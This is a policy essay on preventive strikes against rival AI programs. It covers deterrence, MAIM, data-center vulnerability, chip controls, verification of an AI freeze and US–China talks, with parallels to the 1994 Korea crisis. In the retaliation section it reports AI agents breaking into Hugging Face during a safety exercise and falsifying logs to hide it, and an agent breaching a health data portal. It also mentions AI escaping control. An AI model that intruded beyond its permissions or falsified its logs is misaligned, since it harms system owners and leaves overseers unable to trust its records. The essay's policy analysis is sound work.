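The main motive for a preventive attack on a rival's AI program would be to stop the rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination." If no country can gain such an advantage, that motive largely disappears.

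The usual argument that states will attack a rival's AI program starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months could become very large. The leader could then use its AI to build up its economy and weapons and to interfere with its rivals' programs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that this argument skips a step. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might well dominate a country at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29. What counts is the size of the gap, and several things tend to keep the gap small:

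- Additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it.
- A follower can train its own models on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation.
- A government can steal model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level means resisting the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

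Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralize a large arsenal without the other side noticing in time. A government can keep its missile control systems off any network, and an attempt to disable the missiles physically would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive, so a country that had fallen far behind economically could still be too dangerous to overthrow.

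In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps," and in some fields long before others. He expects no single moment at which one side pulls away. Discoveries still have to be validated and goods manufactured, so a laboratory advantage may take years to become a practical one.

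Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the argument from automated research by arguing that very fast progress makes the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state that has lost control has no strategic advantage. This is a good reason not to race, which is what they set out to show, but it does not reassure a rival, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten the rival too. A rival government that took this danger seriously would have a motive to attack even if it thought American domination impossible.

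The case for racing and the case for expecting attacks both assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who wants the United States to race for this reason must expect other governments to see the advantage too. If those governments put survival first, the race itself makes a war between great powers more likely. An advocate of racing can avoid this conclusion by supposing that rivals will not notice the advantage or will not dare to act.

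### Whether leaders would believe it in time

Delaney thinks China would notice, because it has every reason to watch American AI closely and American companies probably cannot keep out its spies. But if AI improves too suddenly, China may learn of the danger too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months to years would leave China time to respond.

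In 1994 American agencies disagreed about whether North Korea had a bomb, but nobody doubted what a bomb could do. With AI, a rival may find it easier to learn what is being built than to predict its effects. Chinese intelligence could know the size of every American data center and still misjudge the consequences. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

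Writing in 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either government was thinking as MAIM predicts. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. He conceded that this could change if one clear threshold appeared. His evidence is about what officials believed at the time, and beliefs about AI can change much faster than an arsenal or a border.

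Clark notes that advisers who warn leaders about the power of advanced AI could raise the risk of an attack, since the RAND study ties that risk to what leaders believe. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, because they might then discover the danger late and in a crisis.

Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. He defines near-total disempowerment as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.

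### Whether the threat is credible

A government that believes in the danger still has to convince its rival that it will act. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat to punish anyone who crosses it, and that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could end in human extinction, so it has no objection to stopping such projects.

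The red line is the harder of the two. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Self-improving AI research would be hard to use as a line because companies already use AI to write code, and the share of work it does can rise a little every month. A government could also add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

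In 1994, Washington could draw its red line at reprocessing the fuel rods. That was a distinct act at a known building, and international inspectors were there to see whether it had begun, so Scowcroft and Kanter could base an ultimatum on it. Nobody has proposed a red line for AI that an outside observer could check as easily.

Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter. Russia, for example, is deterred near NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly what would get its aircraft shot down. He adds that a government can show where its line is by escalating slowly, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before anything worse. This second reply is plausible for small attacks, which states already carry out against each other, but less reassuring for larger ones. Delaney's list of possible measures ranges from unattributed sabotage to the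 assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would burn out electronics across a continent. He notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's longest-range missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads, so even a limited strike could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Critics also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which each side chooses when to move first, and compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize from winning exceeds

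V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply. If I is 5, D is 1,000 and π is 90 percent, the prize has to be worth about 117 to justify a strike. If π is 10 percent, it has to be worth 9,050. Secure retaliatory forces lower π, which raises this threshold so high that waiting is safe.

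In the model's AI race, waiting is not safe for the slower side. If the leader builds an AGI that it controls, the slower side loses everything and cannot retaliate, and if the leader loses control, the slower side is ruined too. MAIM therefore relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. However, the model assumes that AGI brings total domination, and a slower side whose nuclear weapons survived could still retaliate. Delaney reports that Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the analogy with nuclear deterrence was loose and that the argument stood without it.

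The outcome also depends on how the United States would respond. Delaney thinks the American public would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, or might refuse to be seen giving in. Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and the same chance that the United States would then back down.

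Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent, but the result would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. Delaney's number is therefore best read as a judgment that the prediction is less likely than not to come true, but too likely to ignore. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is compatible with it, because they estimated the chance of war, while most of the attacks Delaney considers likely would be sabotage.

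### Follower against leader, both at once, leader against follower

Most of this literature is about a follower attacking the leader, usually China attacking the United States. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason to attack, because it cannot hope to compete in AI. The nuclear cases offer little guidance here, because the country considering an attack was ahead. The United States in 1964 and 1994 and Israel in 1981, 2007 and 2025 already had nuclear weapons and were trying to keep another country from getting them.

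The nearest precedent for a state that is behind in AI is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union did not attack the American plants but built its own program as fast as it could, with the help of stolen designs, and tested a copy of an American bomb in 1949. A state behind in AI could try the same by stealing model weights, though China has fewer advanced chips and might struggle to make equal use of them. The precedent is also limited because the Soviet Union had no practical way to attack plants in Tennessee and Washington State, while cyberattacks can reach data centers connected to a network.

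A leader could reduce the follower's motive by promising not to use its advantage, but the promise would be hard to believe. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments into the instructions that govern its AI systems, though he doubts that Washington would accept so strict a limit. He also distinguishes between the ability to defeat any adversary and the ability to do so with negligible effort and risk. A leader with only the first ability might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources and could still put American cities at risk.

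If both countries are close to the frontier, each might deter the other, the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want. A simple set of payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helps show what this would require. In the version that favors racing, each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because dominance is doubtful. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

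If the threat of sabotage further lowered the payoff for racing alone, to 2, mutual restraint would become stable, because each country would do best by holding back as long as the other did. But if either expected the other to race, it would still do better to race as well, since 1 is better than 0. Threats alone therefore cannot ensure restraint, and each government would need a way to check what the other was doing. Delaney reaches the same conclusion about a secret attempt to break out.

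Mazarr thinks such a balance would be dangerous even if it held for a while. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had earlier warned, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side studied the other with growing paranoia. Mazarr also points out that a country able to reach superintelligence before its rival struck could cancel the threat. He proposes that both governments pledge not to attack each other's AI projects while they harden and disperse their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, that the United States should make its AI industry resilient rather than try to win the race or limit its pace.

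The two camps give opposite advice about data centers. RAND's researchers want them protected, so that an attack would achieve too little to be tempting. MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security. Protecting data centers seems better if a decisive lead is unlikely, because it removes a cause of war with little downside. If a decisive lead is likely, protection could instead convince a rival that it must attack before the defenses are complete.

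Only an attack by the leader in AI on a follower resembles 1994. The United States was by far the stronger country, already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep North Korea from getting them. An American government with a lead over China in AI could reason the same way. This case deserves the most attention because Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI would have more to lose from a second AGI, and better means of stopping it, than a country that had fallen behind.

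The two cases are less alike in what the leading state fears. A small nuclear arsenal deters a large one, so the United States could not have made North Korea's bombs harmless by building more of its own. If AI advantage depends on the size of the lead, the leading state can protect itself without an attack, by staying ahead or by denying its rival advanced chips. That protection fails if a rival's AI could do catastrophic harm even while two years behind, for instance by helping to design a pathogen or by escaping its makers' control.

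## Whether the restraints of 1994 would protect a rival's AI program

An American government with a lead over China in AI could come to see Chinese data centers the way Clinton's officials saw Yongbyon. It would have to work out what a strike could destroy, how long the damage would last, who would retaliate, what its allies would accept, how much time it had, and whether a deal was possible. A small country's program would raise the same questions but lead to different answers.

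| Restraint | North Korea, 1994 | China's AI program | A small state's AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a strike would miss | Perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium | Finished models, methods and most of the staff | The same, plus any chips it rents abroad |
| Time to recover | Many years, by Ashton Carter's estimate | Perhaps months, longer if chips are scarce | Years, if suppliers refuse new chips |
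| Retaliation | Artillery against Seoul | Nuclear weapons, cyberattack, trade | Mostly cyberattack |
| Allies | South Korea could withhold its army | Taiwan could not block a strike but might suffer first | Usually none in danger |
| Warning | The unloading of the fuel rods | No comparable step | No comparable step |
| A deal | North Korea froze known sites | Both countries would have to freeze | One-sided limits in exchange for chips |

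### What a strike could reach

Large data centers are easy to find because they need distinctive cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may escape notice.

Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. But it has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, in a search limited to large sites and public evidence. An intelligence agency would find more, but if China spread 1.12 million chips over sites of 10,000 each, an attacker would have to find and destroy about 110 sites.

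The trained models are a much worse target for a strike. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. In 1994 nobody outside North Korea knew where its separated plutonium was, but there was enough for one or two bombs at most, and making them would have used it up. A government can copy model weights without limit, and if a company has published them, people around the world already have them.

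Model weights, unlike plutonium, do nothing without chips, and running thousands of copies of a model at once takes a great many chips. Models also fall behind as competitors improve theirs, while North Korea's plutonium from 1989 would still work in a bomb.

Methods are as hard to destroy as weights. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers made about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need sites that satellites can see.

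He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. Israel killed a number of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025, but no raid could remove a workforce of that size. As AI systems take over more of the research, an attacker would also have to find every copy of those systems.

A strike on China's AI program would therefore resemble a strike on Yongbyon after North Korea had separated its plutonium. The attacker could slow the next stage but would still face what the program had already produced.

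### How long the damage would last

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long a bombed AI program would take to recover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time needed to build a data center, or to make AI chips domestically, among the questions that still need research. The American company xAI said it built its first large data center, in Memphis in 2024, in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and Nvidia supplied the chips.

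The value of a delay depends on how far apart the two countries are. Estimates by Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) only a few months behind the frontier in 2026. A six-month gap would grow to 18 months if a strike stopped all large-scale training in China for a year and Chinese companies then resumed exactly where they had stopped.

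After a strike, the rival's researchers would probably resume further ahead than where they stopped, because in the meantime they could download newer open models, train on the answers of American models and read other researchers' published work. North Korea would have had no such shortcut in rebuilding a reactor. The shortcut might not help much, though, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models themselves, and a strike would interrupt their work too.

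After a strike, a shortage of chips would probably delay China more than the damage to its buildings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that China had ordered few while trying to build its own and was "probably many years behind," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad. Bessent was defending the restrictions, so he had reason to play down Chinese progress. But if he is right, China would need years to replace a million chips, and a strike would do lasting harm.

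The same restrictions also give Washington an option short of attacking. In 1994 it could not impose serious sanctions on North Korea without China's help, but it can limit the supply of AI chips with the help of a few companies and friendly governments.

### Who would hit back

China had no nuclear weapons when Washington last thought seriously about bombing its nuclear program, in 1964. It now has hundreds of warheads and missiles that can reach American cities. Fear of retaliation would restrain an American president far more than it did in the 1994 Korean crisis, when the danger was to an ally and to American troops.

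Advanced AI might weaken this restraint. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes how AI could help find missile submarines from tiny disturbances in the water and track missiles that move by road or rail. According to the essay, AI would also help the side hiding its missiles, with better decoys and fake imagery, and any decisive advantage would probably be brief and hard to judge at the time. An American president who believed the advantage was real would be less afraid to order a strike, and Chinese leaders who suspected this might decide to act first.

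Beijing could also respond without weapons. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

The most natural response to an attack on data centers would be to attack the attacker's own. If each country disabled sites with 200,000 chips, China would lose about 18 percent of the chips that Epoch attributes to it. The United States would lose about 1 percent of the world's total, most of which American companies own. The leading country could absorb the losses more easily, although its economy might also depend more on AI. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts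 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces this, more of the targets will be on American soil, and a president would find it harder to overlook an attack there.

A government might also not know who had attacked it, whereas in 1994 North Korea would have been the obvious source of any shelling of Seoul. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. After such incidents, officials with a disabled data center could suspect a rival, an accident or an AI system acting on its own. This uncertainty makes sabotage more tempting and could lead a government to retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered.

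A small state without nuclear weapons could do much less in retaliation, unless it had something like North Korea's artillery or Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Capable AI might let it mount larger cyberattacks than its size would otherwise allow, but its rival would have the same tools and more chips to run them on.

### Taiwan and its chip plants

South Korea's objections mattered in 1994 because the American war plan depended on its army. Bombing Chinese data centers would require no Taiwanese troops, and a cyberattack might require no ally at all. Taiwan would still be an obvious place for China to retaliate, since Beijing claims the island and its nearest point is about 130 kilometers from the mainland.

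Taiwan's largest chip company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips. It also dominates the packaging process that joins them to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale. The high-bandwidth memory comes from only three companies, two of them South Korean.

A blockade or missile attack that closed TSMC's plants would cut off new chips for the American AI program, and the United States could lose the lead it had attacked to protect. The shelling of Seoul in 1994 would have been a catastrophe, but it would not have given North Korea its reactor back.

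Export controls would make the damage from a strike last longer, but they also push China to learn to do without those plants. As it does, it has less to lose from closing them in retaliation.

Taiwan could not veto an American attack, whereas South Korea nearly could in 1994. Taiwan's leaders wanted one in 1964, but a government with a chip industry to lose would probably argue against it, and Washington might not listen. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi Jinping pressed Trump on Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

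### How much warning there would be

In June 1994 officials could see that North Korea had unloaded its reactor. They knew that reprocessing came next and thought they had at least a month or two to prevent it. Several steps in AI development might also warn officials in time to act, but all of them are less clear.

| Step | What a rival could see | Time left for talks |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Many months |
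| Starting a large training run | Perhaps higher power use | Weeks to months |
| Discovering a dangerous ability in tests | Nothing, without a spy or a disclosure | Little, since the model already exists |
| Handing AI research over to AI systems | Very little, because the change is gradual | Unknown |

Data center construction is the earliest warning of an AI program, but also the least informative. A data center that will train a new model looks much like one that will answer customers' questions, and governments cannot treat every new one as a crisis. The events most informative to a rival take place inside a company.

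The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because weather aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive debris, and even then some senior officials did not want to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that nothing equivalent will reveal the first superintelligence, and that governments will probably recognize it slowly.

The wait before North Korea could reprocess its spent fuel gave Jimmy Carter time to visit Pyongyang. Without a similar pause, a government that feared a rival's AI might hesitate until a strike was pointless, or attack early on a guess. Debs and Monteiro found this second danger in hidden arms buildups.

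### An AI version of the freeze

An agreement modeled on the one of 1994 would need five main parts:

- Each country would declare its large data centers and move its AI chips into them.
- Inspectors would count the chips and check what they were doing.
- Chip makers would report every new chip, so that none reached a hidden site.
- Companies could go on running their existing models but would stop training more capable ones and stop the research that leads to them.
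- The side that gave up more would receive something in return.

Inspecting the declared sites looks feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sealed cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. If inspectors were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. The two researchers consider only the technical problem, not the legal or commercial ones. Permanent inspectors at least have a precedent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors also visit data centers during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

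Counting new chips would also be easier than tracking uranium, which many countries can mine. If governments controlled new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Inspectors could test North Korea's first declaration in 1992 because plutonium's isotopes record its history. An ordinary AI chip keeps no such record of its past work, although researchers have proposed ways for developers to prove afterwards how they trained a model.

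The fuel oil North Korea received could heat boilers but not power tanks. Chips with slow connections between them might be a rough equivalent for AI, because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly to train a large model, while a few can run a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on these connections promising and says existing technology could probably impose them. It also warns that a government could split a training run among several innocent-looking data centers, and that better methods keep reducing the computing a run needs. China's small orders for the H200 chip also suggest that second-rate chips might not tempt Beijing.

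The biggest difference is that in 1994 only North Korea froze its program. China would be unlikely to stop while American companies continued, so the United States would have to stop as well. Both would have reason to object, because a freeze would hold China in second place and keep the United States from pulling further ahead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

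### The hidden second path

North Korea froze its plutonium plants but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. A government that wanted to cheat on an AI freeze could keep using the same chips, in smaller numbers, at an undeclared site.

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Running 10,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than outside estimates of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. China could do this with less than 1 percent of the chips Epoch estimates it has, at a site near the limit of what satellites reliably detect.

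Better methods would make the same site more dangerous each year. If they halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, after two years the site could produce a result that would once have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is why Scher argues that a halt would have to cover research as well as chips.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, from AI review of companies' code to polygraphs, and admits some may prove undesirable. Whistleblowers and informants are the most important for finding secret projects. An American financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests adding asylum for their families. He also suggests short-notice international searches, like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse. No government has ever requested one under the convention. When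 the IAEA first demanded a comparable inspection of undeclared sites, in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail, and they cannot rule out concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Developers could eventually train models over networks of thousands of consumer devices, which would escape any system designed around specialized chips.

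Even so, a freeze could be worth having. A hidden site with 10,000 chips has a hundredth of the computing power of a million inspected chips. But a side that found evidence of cheating would still be tempted to abandon the whole freeze, as Washington did in 2002.

A secret AI project would matter sooner than North Korea's secret enrichment program did, because it could begin with a copy of its government's best model, while North Korean engineers began with a few dozen sample centrifuges. An AI freeze would also be quicker to undo. North Korea needed about six months to separate the plutonium in its stored rods, but a government that expelled inspectors from its data centers could begin a training run almost at once.

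### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing are far from such an agreement. On 20 September 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Two days later, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, though narrower cooperation was possible.

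During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

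After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said the two would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The military understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, or which operations count as major. But according to the Chinese account, Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control, so the two governments seem to agree on the principle.

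In these announcements, neither government has offered to list its data centers, count its chips or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still help in one kind of crisis, when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely trigger.

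The channel would do little to address a government's fear that its rival would succeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

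### The choice in numbers, for AI

The formula for the 1994 decision also applies to a rival's AI program. B is again the benefit of stopping the program, s is the chance that a strike would stop it, and f is the chance that a deal would. W is the loss from a full war, and c and k are the losses from the strike and the deal. All the numbers are invented, including those for Korea.

| Case | B | s | f | W | c | k | Strike beats a deal if the risk of war is below | Strike beats doing nothing if it is below |
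|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 5 | 5 | 3% | 18% |
| China, bombing | 300 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| China, secret cyberattack | 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 5 | 30 | Never | 0.25% |
| China, if losing the race were as bad as nuclear war | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
| Small state | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Never | 30% |

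The assumptions in the Chinese rows are that a strike would be less likely to work than in Korea, that a deal would be less likely to hold, and that a war could become nuclear. Under these assumptions, bombing makes sense only if the risk of war is below about 0.3 percent. If a strike were certain to work, the limit would rise only to 2 percent.

The result depends on how much a leader values stopping the program. A leader who thought that losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear war would accept a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, or 40 percent if no deal were on offer. The disputed question of whether an AI lead would be decisive therefore matters more than any improvement an air force could make.

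A secret cyberattack does poorly because it would probably achieve little. But governments already break into each other's networks without starting wars, and a president might well put the risk of war below 0.25 percent. If no deal were available, a secret cyberattack would be the most likely attack on a Chinese program under the formula.

For the small state, a deal is better than a strike even if the strike carries no risk of war, mainly because the state's suppliers could enforce the deal by withholding chips. If the chance that the state would keep the deal were only one in five, a strike would be better whenever its risk of war was under 20 percent. A country that already had its chips, refused all limits and had no nuclear weapons, strong protector or artillery near an ally's capital would be about as exposed to a strike as Syria was in 2007.
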